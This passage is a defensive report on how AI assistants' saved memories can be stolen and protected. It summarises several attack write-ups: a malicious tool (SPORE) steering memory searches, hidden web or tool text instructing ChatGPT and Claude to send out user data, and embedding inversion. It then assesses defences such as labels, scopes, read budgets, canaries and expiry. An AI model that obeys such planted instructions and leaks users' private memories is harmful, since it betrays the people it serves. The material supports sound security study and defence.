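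Approving a site with many customers may allow data to reach any customer's account, not just the intended one. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that Claude's programming environment could send data out through Anthropic's own file service, which the default settings allowed it to contact. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* reports that Anthropic first dismissed this as a model safety issue, outside its programme for security reports, then accepted it as a valid security issue on 30 October. An address list should therefore also specify which account on the site may receive data.

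Programmers can make mistakes in the check. According to Sonatype's *CVE 2026 24052*, older versions of Claude Code only checked whether an address began with a trusted name. An attacker could register a longer domain that began with that name, and Claude Code might contact it without asking the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111. Anthropic's guide also warns developers about domains that replace a Latin letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet.

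None of these address checks would have stopped SPORE, because the developer had approved the weather service and the assistant sent the memories to that service's correct address.

### Giving each tool only the memory it needs

To stop attacks like SPORE, Gao and colleagues propose limiting the memory that each tool can receive. The provider would sort memory items by sensitivity and give every tool a scope. A weather service might get Ana's town, and a restaurant booking service might get her diet and allergies. Ordinary software would enforce the scopes. The researchers didn't test the proposal.

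The limit, like the audience rule, should apply before items enter the context. For example, while the assistant is handling a reply from the weather service, it should search only the weather scope.

A simpler option is to search memory only with the user's own words, not with tool replies. SPORE could then no longer steer the search. But the tool could still receive whatever the assistant had recalled for the user's question, and the assistant might fail to retrieve a memory it needed halfway through a long task.

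*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer that controls everything an agent reads, remembers and does. An agent would have only the permissions that its developer declared, its operator allowed and the current situation justified. Each tool would come with a list of the files, network connections and other resources it needs. If a task combines several tools, AgentKernel keeps only the permissions they all share, so adding a tool can never give the agent more power. Taken literally, that rule could be very restrictive. A task that combines a tool for reading health notes with one for sending email might be allowed to do neither.

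Scopes also do little against a malicious tool that has a good reason to receive sensitive data. Every record in SPORE's main experiment was medical, so a fake appointment service with access to health memories could have asked for all 200, though an appointment usually needs only one or two. The assistant service would also have to limit how much each tool receives, or raise an alarm when a tool receives far more than usual.

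### Labels that follow private data

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind. FIDES gives each piece of text a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source.

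When the model reads several texts, the labels combine. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the sets of permitted readers, the readers permitted for the whole context are

*C* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

The context is trusted only if every text in it is trusted. A tool call that reveals information to the people or services in *S* may go ahead only if *S* ⊆ *C*. Liu's audience rule is similar, but it applies to what enters the context rather than what leaves the assistant.

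In a hypothetical example, Ana attaches an article about back pain and asks her assistant to email her sister Rosa the exercises that would suit her. Ana's assistant memory contains a note about her slipped disc, which Rosa may also see.

| What the model reads | Its own label | Label of the whole context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone may read it, trusted | Anyone, trusted |
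| The note about her slipped disc | Ana and Rosa, trusted | Ana and Rosa, trusted |
| The attached article | Anyone, untrusted | Ana and Rosa, untrusted |

Suppose the service also requires a trusted context for important actions such as sending email. After reading only the request, the assistant may search the web. Once it has read the note, it may email Rosa but not search the web, because the search company isn't a permitted reader. After it reads the article, it cannot send anything without Ana's approval. If the article contains hidden instructions to send the diagnosis to a stranger, following them would break both rules.

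The readers' rule also stops Paul's trick with the alphabet. The model chose the letter in the address after reading private data, so the request has the same label as that data, even though the letter looks harmless. This works only if the service treats opening a web page as sending information.

The labels also block the email that Ana asked for, because the article is untrusted. FIDES can avoid this by storing the article in a variable, a named container that the main model can pass on without reading it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the article and the note and puts a list of exercises in another variable. The main model then emails that list to Rosa. Because the main model never reads the article, hidden text in the article can't change the recipient, but that text could still add a harmful exercise to the list.

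### What labels cost and miss

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched the policy checks off, practical attacks still worked even though FIDES hid text in variables. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra steps reduced usefulness by 6.3 per cent.

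CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the work more strictly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one model reads only the user's request and plans the task, while another reads untrusted text but can't use tools. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the policy before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable number of tasks.

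*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines the same approach in systems with several agents. If one agent finds hostile text in a database and passes it to another, both treat the text as untrusted, so it can't change what either of them does. According to the paper, CaMeL causes a fairly modest reduction in usefulness, which will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

These results are encouraging, but AgentDojo tests banking, travel, Slack and office tasks rather than persistent memory. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that some of the benchmark's planted instructions replace information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill it should pay. An agent can't complete those tasks under any defence, so scores under attack can make defences look less useful than they are.

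Labels are most inconvenient when the assistant has to read something before it can decide what to do. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent must read the list to plan the work, and anyone who can add to the list might add a hostile instruction. FIDES can let the second model answer narrow questions, in a fixed format, about hidden text, which leaves little room for such instructions. That works for a date or a yes-or-no answer, but not for an open-ended list of tasks.

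Many legitimate uses of memory also involve telling a company something private. For example, a strict label would block a restaurant search that mentions a remembered diet. The user could allow the search company to see dietary preferences but not health notes, although a nut allergy might belong in either category.

Labels have to stay with information when the assistant saves it. Otherwise, the assistant could save text from a hostile web page as a trusted memory. Zou and colleagues give the example of a chat that contains a user's preference, a private email and an extract from a web page. If every memory from the chat gets one combined label, even the harmless preference is marked secret and untrusted. AgentKernel therefore works out which parts of the chat support each new memory and combines only those parts' labels.

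That would keep far more memories usable, but Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, so that a memory gets too permissive a label. AgentKernel adds a second barrier by listing, before each tool runs, the files and network addresses the tool may use. The operating system enforces the list, but a mislabelled memory could still be sent to an address on it. The paper supports the design with a security analysis, so experiments are still needed to measure how often the labels are wrong.

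### Asking the user first

A service can also ask the user for approval before sending private data out. This helps when the software can't determine whether a transfer is legitimate, as with Ana's email to Rosa. Ana can see that the recipient is right and approve the email in a couple of seconds.

But people stop reading such requests if they see too many. Costa and colleagues warn about this confirmation fatigue, and about attackers who trick users into approving a transfer. Asking before every web page would make the assistant tiresome to use, and asking once per site would let Paul's attack continue after a single approval.

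The wording of the request matters too. If the assistant asks whether it may open a page whose address ends in "a", Ana has no reason to refuse. A better request would tell her that the assistant has read her health notes and that the site's owner could learn something from them. For a tool call, the request should show the exact data and the recipient. That would expose SPORE quickly, because a weather service has no use for three medical records.

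It makes sense to save these questions for transfers that break a label rule or exceed a tool's scope. The service should refuse the transfer if nobody answers, since agents often work while their users are away.

### Keeping memory away from the web

The simplest way to break the dangerous combination is to keep memory and untrusted web pages apart. OpenAI tried this by having a second model, SearchGPT, read web pages for ChatGPT. Tenable found that SearchGPT was easy to manipulate but had no access to the user's memories, so a hostile page could not get them directly from it.

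However, SearchGPT's answers went back into the conversation. Tenable got SearchGPT to end an answer with instructions for ChatGPT, which followed them when the user sent another message. A display fault hid the instructions from the user. The separation failed because ChatGPT had access to the memories, even though SearchGPT did not. A label marking SearchGPT's answer as untrusted could have prevented this if the software had enforced it on every later tool call.

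OpenAI also tried to separate memory from connected services such as Gmail by preventing ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used one of these services. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read memory first and then open Gmail. An attacker could plant a memory with an instruction to read a particular email, which contained the rest of the instructions.

A sound rule would stop the assistant from both recalling private memory and opening outside pages in the same chat, whichever came first. Users would lose some of the convenience of memory. For example, they would have to type their diet again when searching for a restaurant. An assistant that loads a summary of the user's life into every chat could never use the web under this rule.

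Users can already apply a version of this rule themselves. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't use memory, so a hostile page opened in one can't access saved memories. But the user has to remember to start a temporary chat before opening the page.

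## The case for watching how much memory is read

Every control described so far can fail. A programmer may forget the account check on one path, an identity resolver may match a phone number to the wrong person, and a developer may approve a weather service that later turns hostile. The fourth view is that some control will eventually fail, so the service should detect the failure quickly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that companies should expect attacks on AI applications as a normal part of running them, and monitor for those attacks as they already do on laptops and servers. Their position paper reports no experiments.

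Volume is worth monitoring because no one can copy a whole memory store without reading a lot of it. Each request may look like an ordinary question, and the account filter may correctly allow all of them, but the attacker still has to retrieve hundreds of different items. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when an assistant answers from a collection of documents, protecting the whole collection requires looking across many queries rather than checking each one separately. Of the 64 attack papers reviewed in the survey, 31 covered attacks aimed at the collection as a whole, although some of those attacks poison the collection rather than copy it. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers addressed attacks of this kind.

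Counting reads won't reveal a small theft, though. Someone who only wants to know about Ana's slipped disc needs to read just one item.

### What to log for each read

The service should write a log entry every time anything reads memory.

| Field | Example | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ana's account number | Reading that covers most of one store |
| Session | A login from a laptop Ana hasn't used before | A stolen session |
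| Requesting tool or credential | The weather service, or a support worker's key | One reader with access to many accounts |
| Items returned | The numbers of three memory items, without their text | Reading that keeps reaching new items |
| Destination | The context, then the weather service's server | Items leaving the account |

Zhang and colleagues recommend linking each query to the user who made it and the documents it returned, so that the service can detect what they call retrieval shotgunning, in which someone asks unusually broad questions to pull in as many documents as possible.

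The destination is the hardest field to fill in. If the assistant recalls three items and then calls the weather service, it may be unclear which of them influenced the call. Comparing the items with the text sent misses paraphrases, while counting all three as received by the weather service overstates the leak. A cautious operator would record both figures.

The retrieval code has to write the log entry, because many assistants search memory automatically before each call to the model, and a log of tool calls won't show those searches. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes this gap in a detector for planted memories. The detector reads records of tool calls, so two known attacks that use automatic retrieval are outside its scope. SPORE, the malicious-tool attack, also depends on automatic retrieval, so a log of tool calls would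 show the repeated calls to the weather service but not the memory searches between them.

If someone copies the database or a backup directly, only the access logs of that storage can show it.

### How many reads a theft takes

A thief who wants a fraction *f* of *N* items, and gets *k* items per retrieval, needs at least

*fN* / *k*

retrievals. Taking 80 per cent of 200 items at *k* = 3 means taking 160 items, which requires at least 54 retrievals.

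That minimum assumes that no item comes up twice. If each retrieval returned three items at random, the thief would need about 107 retrievals. Real attacks also retrieve the same records more than once. MEXTRA's 30 inputs retrieved 55 different records out of a possible 120 from the hospital assistant, and 27 out of a possible 90 from the shopping assistant. SPORE's choice of topics reduces this repetition.

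Still, 54 retrievals isn't many. Under the usual limits of 5 to 20 tool calls per question, a malicious tool could in principle make them all in 3 to 11 questions and complete the theft within minutes.

A read budget slows a thief down by capping the number of distinct items a reader can get in a given period. At 20 distinct items a day, reading 160 items would take at least eight days, which gives the service and the owner time to notice. Repeat reads don't count towards the budget, so Ana's assistant can use the note about her diet every day. The budget has to carry over from one chat to the next, or the thief could reset it by starting a new chat.

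Counting items can be misleading when some items hold much more than others. A summary of 100 chats is a single item, but a thief who gets it hardly needs the chats themselves. If the service records which sources went into each summary, as Liu's audience rule requires, it can count the summary as 100 items against the budget.

### Why coverage tells more than a count of requests

Coverage is the share of the store that a reader has seen. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the sets of items returned by *n* retrievals, then

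coverage = |*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ| / *N*

The union counts each item once, however often it is retrieved. The table shows invented data for one week in a store of 200 items with *k* = 3.

| Reader | Retrievals | Distinct items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, planning meals and a holiday | 60 | 24 | 12% |
| An app that repeats one request because of a fault | 500 | 3 | 1.5% |
| A thief who rarely gets the same item twice | 54 | 160 | 80% |

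An alarm based on the number of requests would go off for the faulty app and possibly for Ana. The thief made the fewest requests of the three but had by far the highest coverage.

Coverage works less well for small stores. The users in Garimella's analysis had about 16 saved memories each, so six retrievals at *k* = 3 could return all of them. An owner might easily make that many retrievals in an ordinary week.

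This measure also needs a different starting point when the assistant loads a summary of everything into each chat, because the context then covers the whole store from the first message. The service should instead measure how much of the store has reached each outside recipient, which should stay near zero for most tools.

### Three levels of bulk access

Bulk access can take place within one account or across thousands, and an alarm designed for one level can miss the others completely.

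| Level | Signal | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One session reads most of one store | Coverage rises quickly, over topics unrelated to the conversation | Pause memory in that session, ask the user to log in again and notify the owner |
| One tool or recipient receives items from many accounts | Across all accounts, the tool receives more items, or more sensitive ones, than its job requires | Cut off the tool for every account, then notify the affected owners |
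| One employee, key or service reads many accounts | The reader opens far more accounts than usual, has no recorded reason, or sends out a lot of data afterwards | Suspend the access or replace the key, and have someone outside the team check the log |

Suppose a weather service receives three memory items from each of its 10,000 users. It then holds 30,000 items, but only 1.5 per cent of a typical user's store of 200. The reads from any one account would be too few to trigger an alarm, so the provider has to add up what each recipient receives across all accounts.

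Gao and colleagues report that when people authorise a tool through OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving one service access to another, the attacker can also link the stolen items to individual users. This gives the attacker personal profiles rather than anonymous facts.

A tool can also become malicious after approval, so the provider should compare what the tool receives this week with what it received when it was new and with what similar tools receive.

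For employees and internal services, companies can use behavioural baselines, or records of what a person or program normally does, as they do when monitoring databases and looking for insider threats. For example, a support worker may usually open 12 customers' memories a day, each with an open support request. Opening 300 in an afternoon would be unusual, and opening 12 without any support requests would be suspicious even though the number is normal.

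Automatic jobs need a different baseline. A nightly summarising job may read every account, so counting the accounts it reads won't help detect exfiltration. But the job should always write each summary back to the account it came from, so an alarm should go off if the job's key is used to copy items anywhere else.

Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for staff who repeatedly inspect a particular user's logs. For stolen AI models, they also suggest matching privileged access with sudden increases in outgoing data, which would make sense for memory too. They point out that a reader who keeps approaching a limit without exceeding it may be trying to avoid detection. These ideas are sensible, but they give no thresholds or test results, so it is unclear how well baselines would work for assistant memory.

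### Canary records

A canary record is a planted fake item. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating such decoys for companies, explains that any access to one is a strong warning because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

Canaries are much better at detecting bulk theft than small thefts. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which a thief picks one item at random from *m* real ones and *c* canaries. If the detector misses a fraction β of the canaries that leak, the chance of an alarm is

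*c* / (*m* + *c*) × (1 − β)

With 200 real items, 5 canaries and a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of detecting a thief who takes one item at random is only 2.4 per cent. The chance rises quickly as the thief takes more. Ignoring detector errors, someone who takes 20 of the 205 items at random has a 40 per cent chance of taking at least one canary. Someone who takes 160 would avoid all five only about once in 2,350 attempts.

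These figures assume that the thief can't recognise the canaries. *PHANTOM* warns that decoys made from templates are easy to spot, because they lack the names and habits of the organisation they are supposed to belong to. A canary in Ana's memory would have to sound like Ana, which conflicts with the need to keep it so far from her interests that her own questions never retrieve it.

Top-*k* retrieval makes this harder because an ordinary question could bring up a canary just to fill the last place, unless the developer also sets a minimum similarity score. The software should also remove the canary before the model sees it, or the assistant might ask Ana about a boat she doesn't own. Removing it doesn't affect the alarm, which needs only the attempt to retrieve it.

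Some canaries can raise an alarm after they have been stolen. *DICOMHawk* (2026) describes a decoy store of medical images, filled with public scans under invented names and hospital numbers. Some of its records contain a PDF with an invisible image that alerts the defenders when a thief opens the file. A memory item is usually one line of text, which can't raise an alarm by itself, but it could include a link that does.

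Canaries are probably most useful for detecting failures of account isolation. Zhang and colleagues propose occasionally planting a unique fake string in one customer's context and scanning other customers' outputs for it. Ana's canary should never appear in an answer to Ben, so even one appearance is strong evidence of a leak. This effectively runs the two-account test continuously on the live service.

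### Adding up slow leaks

A patient attacker can get information out in pieces too small to trigger an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar tested a running total as a defence against this, with credentials such as passwords and access keys as the secrets. After each reply, a trained model estimates how many bits of information about the secret the reply revealed, and the system adds this to the conversation's total. When the total reaches 90 per cent of a set limit, the system removes the riskiest parts of the reply, and at 100 per cent it blocks the reply.

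A test of the running total used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. With a budget of 10 bits, the running total detected 90 per cent of the attacks, on average at the ninth turn. Canary credentials alone detected 6 per cent, and a filter that judged each turn separately detected 12 per cent.

The attacks the detector missed leaked information early and ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the service stores it across sessions. The estimate for one turn can't exceed about 4.1 bits, however much that turn reveals, so catching a large leak in a single turn requires a different detector.

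The prototype's most serious gap for assistant memory is that it checks the text of replies but not the parameters of tool calls, which SPORE uses. Chauhan and Revankar recommend extending the checks to those parameters, but haven't tested this.

### Detecting copied text as it comes out

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents CanaryRAG, which detects when an assistant is copying out the passages it has retrieved. Before the model receives the passages, CanaryRAG inserts meaningless random strings at the beginnings of sentences. The model almost never repeats these strings when answering an ordinary question, but it usually does when following an instruction to copy the passages. If the strings appear, CanaryRAG stops the answer partway through.

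An attacker who knows about the strings can tell the model to leave them out or to encode its answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second check in parallel, giving another model the same user input and an instruction to repeat the strings. The strings appear in that model's output unless the user input contains an instruction to suppress or disguise them, so their absence also raises an alarm.

The second check makes little difference to ordinary attacks but a large one to attacks designed to avoid the first.

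| Attack | Detected by the first check alone | Detected by both |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Tells the model to leave out the strings | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Tells the model to encode or reword its output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08 to 0.15 per cent of harmless questions. One attack recovered 97.4 per cent of a collection of 500 passages of medical conversation without a defence and 1.6 per cent with CanaryRAG, even though the attacker could continue after each alarm. Replies took about as long with CanaryRAG as without it, but the system used about 1.9 times as much computing.

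A real service would block someone after several alarms. Xie and colleagues calculate the risk to an honest user from *W*, the number of questions in a period, *p*, the false alarm rate, and *h*, the number of alarms that leads to a block:

P(wrongly blocked) = Σ C(*W*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)^(*W* − *i*), summed from *i* = *h* to *W*

If the system blocks an account after three alarms and the false alarm rate is 0.15 per cent, a legitimate user who asks 100 questions has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being blocked. An attacker whose attempts each have a 94 per cent chance of detection would probably reach three alarms on the third or fourth attempt. The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but someone whose work often involves quoting documents could set off many.

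CanaryRAG suits company documents better than personal memory. Xie and colleagues aim to prevent the reconstruction of a whole collection, not the disclosure of any one fact. They argue that a summary is of little use to a thief who wants the original text. But a paraphrase is enough for a thief to learn that Ana has a slipped disc. Ana might also ask her own assistant to list everything it remembers about her, which would look just like an attack.

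### Slowing the theft and tracing the copies

Some defences limit theft without raising an alarm while it happens. *RAGFort* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduces what a thief can get from each query. It reorganises the index so that topics are further apart, which makes it harder to move from one to the next. A second model checks the wording of each answer and replaces parts that reveal too much of the source.

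RAGFort reduced the share of passages recovered to 51% of the undefended rate on collections of medical questions, company emails and maths problems, while lowering accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 2.5 percentage points. When Xie and colleagues tested it on their own three collections, it reduced recovery to 60% of the undefended rate. A thief who gets half as much per query needs more queries, which gives a coverage alarm more time to go off.

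Watermarked canaries help after the theft. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, add invented documents to a collection and leave the real ones unchanged. The model that writes the invented documents slightly favours words from a secret list. If the owner suspects that another company's assistant uses the stolen collection, they ask it about the invented subjects and count the listed words in its answers. For *T* words or word fragments, of which *G* are on the list, the test score is

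*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

where γ is the share expected by chance, set to one half in their tests. With 120 listed words out of 200, the score is 2.8, which would rarely happen by chance. Using one question, the method detected the stolen collection 29 per cent of the time at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. With 12 questions, it succeeded every time.

This shows that somebody is reusing a stolen collection, but not that somebody is reading it now. It could help a company whose shared knowledge turns up in a competitor's product, but it wouldn't help Ana if a blackmailer only read her memories.

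CanaryRAG, RAGFort and watermarked canaries were tested on document collections, and the running total was tested on credentials, so none of these tests measured protection for personal memory. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that no single defence gives complete protection.

### Responding to an alarm

The first response to an alarm should be automatic, because a theft that takes minutes will be over before anyone reads an email alert. It should also be easy to reverse, since some alarms will be false. Pausing memory meets both conditions. The assistant can still answer questions while memory is paused, so a wrongly suspected user loses only some convenience for a while.

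An early alarm limits how much a thief can take. If the service pauses memory at 25 per cent coverage of a 200-item store, the thief already has 50 items, which takes at least 17 retrievals at *k* = 3, but the other 150 are still safe. Before that point, the service can slow the reader, for example by lowering *k* or adding a delay after each search that returns only new items.

The next step depends on how the items are leaving. Asking for the password and a second form of identification would stop someone who has only stolen a login token. It wouldn't stop a malicious weather service, because Ana herself would pass the check. Stopping the weather service requires cutting off the tool, which wouldn't affect someone with a stolen token. If the cause is unclear, the assistant service should do both.

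Text that SPORE has planted in memory may also remain after the service cuts off the tool. The service should therefore log what each tool causes the assistant to save, as well as what the tool receives, so it can find and quarantine the planted text.

The provider should notify the owner by email or on another device, since a thief may control the current session. A useful notice includes the time of the reading, the tool or login responsible and the items read. Ana can then tell whether it was her and decide whether to change a password or warn a relative whose details were read. If an employee is suspected, someone outside that employee's team should investigate and send the notice.

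### The privacy cost of the logs

A read log that includes queries and recalled items becomes another copy of the memory store. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its monitoring system saves the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

Logging item numbers instead of text avoids most of this. But an entry showing that Ana's assistant sent three health items to a fertility clinic on Tuesday would still be revealing, so access to the log needs to be restricted and logged too. Zhang and colleagues also recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the software masks before saving, since a drop can be a sign of a fault.

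Detecting a theft that takes eight days requires at least eight days of records, and a thief who takes one item a day could need 160 days. Keeping every query for that long would be hard to justify. To calculate coverage, though, the service only needs to know which items each reader has received. For a store of 200 items, that record takes 25 bytes per reader and contains no queries or times. The provider could delete the detailed entries after a few weeks and keep only this record for longer.

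Monitoring across accounts needs even less detail. To detect the hostile weather service, the provider's central system needs only each tool's daily totals of accounts, items and sensitive items. Each detailed log can stay inside its own account, where Ana can read hers. She may recognise a strange login or an unnecessary tool call that no automatic threshold would detect.

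## The case for storing less and encrypting the rest

Filters, audience rules and alarms all protect records that the provider already holds and can read. The fifth view is that the provider should store less and encrypt the rest, because nobody can steal a note that the assistant never saved, or read an encrypted one without the key. Both measures also help when someone copies the whole database.

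### What to leave out

Leaving something out of memory is easier than deleting it later, because one remark soon turns into several copies. The obvious things to leave out are credentials, health details and facts about other people.

Many access keys have a fixed format, so ordinary software can catch them before the assistant saves anything. A password made from a pet's name and a number is harder to spot. Health details have no fixed format, so a model has to judge what counts as one. Claude leaves them out by default, and if a user opts in to saving them and later changes their mind, Anthropic removes the sensitive items already saved. Facts about other people are the hardest to exclude because they often make memory useful. A reasonable compromise would be to save the fact without the name, since "sister is allergic to nuts" is all an assistant needs to choose a restaurant.

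Agents can discard much more. The system in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) throws away temporary files, failed attempts, tool logs and the model's reasoning after each session, and replaces raw data with a short description of its structure.

Providers also have a legal reason to store fewer inferences about their users. Loomba and Leong point out that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, just like the facts the consumer supplied.

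### What a 90-day expiry removes

Suppose an assistant saves *r* items a day for *T* days, deletes each one after *E* days, and keeps deleted items in backups for another *B* days. Someone who copies everything once gets

*r* × min(*T*, *E* + *B*)

items. In an invented example, Ana's assistant has saved one item every two days for three years.

| Policy | Items exposed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
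| No expiry | 548 | 100% |
| 90-day expiry | 45 | 8% |
| 90-day expiry, with backups kept 30 days longer | 60 | 11% |
| 90-day expiry, except for 40 older facts that Ana chose to keep | 85 | 16% |

Expiry reduces what a thief learns about each person, but a breach of a million stores like Ana's would still expose a million people. Expiry also protects less against an intruder who stays. Someone with access for a year would get the 45 items stored at the start and about 183 added later, so the service still needs alarms.

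Summaries and other derived items can keep information past its expiry date. If a nightly job rewrites Ana's summary and gives it a new date each time, a remark from three years ago may never expire. The summary should take the expiry date of its oldest source, or the job should rebuild it from the items that have not expired.

ChatGPT and Claude both keep ordinary personal chats until the user deletes them. Organisations on Claude's enterprise plan can set their own retention period, which runs from the chat's last activity, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. A chat that someone keeps using may therefore never expire. Even when a chat expires, the memory entries made from it remain, so administrators can't rely on a 90-day chat limit to clear them.

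### Temporary chats and separate projects

A temporary chat creates no new memories, but it may still read existing ones. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users choose between a personalised and an unpersonalised version before their first message. Only the unpersonalised version keeps saved memories away from a hostile web page. Claude's equivalent, the incognito chat, neither uses nor creates memory.

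Neither kind of chat is deleted immediately. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. On Claude's team and enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days and includes them in the organisation's data exports.

The choice of model can also set a minimum retention period. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the company keeps all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Recalled memory items are part of the prompt, so Anthropic may still have a copy of an item for a few weeks after a developer deletes it from their own store.

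Both companies also offer separate memory for each project, which limits what one chat can access but doesn't reduce what the companies store. If Ana keeps her divorce papers in one project and her holiday plans in another, a hostile travel site shouldn't be able to learn about the divorce through project memory, but someone who steals her login or the database still gets both.

### What happens after the user presses delete

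Suppose Ruth, the chemistry teacher, deletes the September chat about her sensor. The copies of what she said follow different clocks.

| Copy | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The chat | Disappears from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Disappears from view at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days |
| A saved memory made from it | Stays until Ruth deletes it, after which OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Stays until Ruth deletes it |
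| What the assistant learned from many chats together | Goes within 30 days if she turns off the use of chat history, with no stated limit if she only deletes the chat | In the older version, updates within 24 hours of the deletion |
| A file saved from the chat | Stays until she deletes it separately | No separate period stated |

The retention times for chats come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI adds that its backups may hold an inactive Library file for up to 30 more days. Neither company's help pages give a separate period for the search index.

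Press coverage has confused these retention periods. According to the headline of *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), on the news site GCN, the memory summary survives its deleted chat for up to 30 more days. OpenAI's 30 days apply to logs of memories that the user has deleted, and to what ChatGPT learned from past chats after the user turns that feature off. A saved memory has no end date after its chat is deleted, so the headline understates the problem. Claude's newer memory has the same problem, although its older version removed deleted conversations from the summary within a day.

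OpenAI may keep chats longer for security or legal reasons. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company keeps it for up to two years and the related scores for up to seven. If users allow training on their chats, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years, and deleting a chat doesn't remove it from models the company has already trained.

Developers who run their own memory software can also keep text they think they have deleted. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found in *Forget the Lineage* that when version 2.2.1 of mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

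The search index has a similar weakness. Many vector databases only mark an entry as deleted, because removing it would mean repairing the graph of links around it. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 entries into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500 through its normal interface. Searches no longer returned those entries, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. A thief could do the same with a backup of that file.

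### Turning embeddings back into text

A leftover embedding can reveal the text it was made from, even though it is only a list of numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* with a method called Vec2Text. A trained model first guesses the text from the embedding. The software embeds that guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the wording. The software repeats this up to 50 times, keeping the guesses whose embeddings are closest to the original.

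With an openly available embedding model, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92 per cent of texts that were 32 tokens (words or word fragments) long. It also recovered 89 per cent of full names from short extracts of clinical notes in which invented names had replaced the real ones. With an older OpenAI embedding model, the rate of exact recovery fell from 61 per cent at 32 tokens to 8 per cent at about 81. Most items in personal memory are a single sentence, so the difficulty of recovering longer texts gives them little protection.

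Seputis, Li and colleagues reproduced the main result in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), with 94 per cent exact recovery. They also recovered 36 per cent of easy passwords and 4 per cent of hard ones, though the attack model hadn't been trained specifically on passwords. But the attack is sensitive to length. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 5 per cent of 32-token texts exactly.

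Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's small embedding model. From the OpenAI model's embeddings, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health questions and 24.5 per cent of general instructions, ignoring capitalisation and spaces at the ends. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a memory item. The health figure may overstate how well the attack works, because many such questions start with the same words and the researchers didn't test how much the attack could guess without the embedding. But they allowed only five corrections, so an attacker who made more might recover more.

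Attackers also need less preparation than they did in 2023. Earlier methods needed between 100,000 and 5 million leaked training samples, according to *ALGEN* (2025), which presents an attack that needs only a few. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovers the main meaning of a text without training a new model for each kind of embedding. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) lists another method, Zero2Text, that needs no leaked text, only the ability to query the embedding model.

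Simple defences help somewhat. Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to each embedding, which cut their word-overlap score for reconstruction to 13 per cent of its original level and lowered search quality by only 2 per cent. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) is more sceptical, because a developer can add only so much noise before search stops being useful. Seputis and colleagues instead rounded the numbers in each embedding to 8 bits, which barely affected search. This cut the reconstruction score by more than half on four collections, but by only about a quarter on a collection of short questions, the texts most like memory items. An attacker could also train on noisy or rounded embeddings, which these tests didn't cover.

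An ordinary memory store keeps the text next to its embedding, so a thief who copies both does not need to reconstruct the text from the embedding. Reconstruction matters when the index is stored elsewhere, such as with an outside database company, or when it outlasts the text. Deleting an item should therefore include destroying its embedding.

### Deleting by destroying the key

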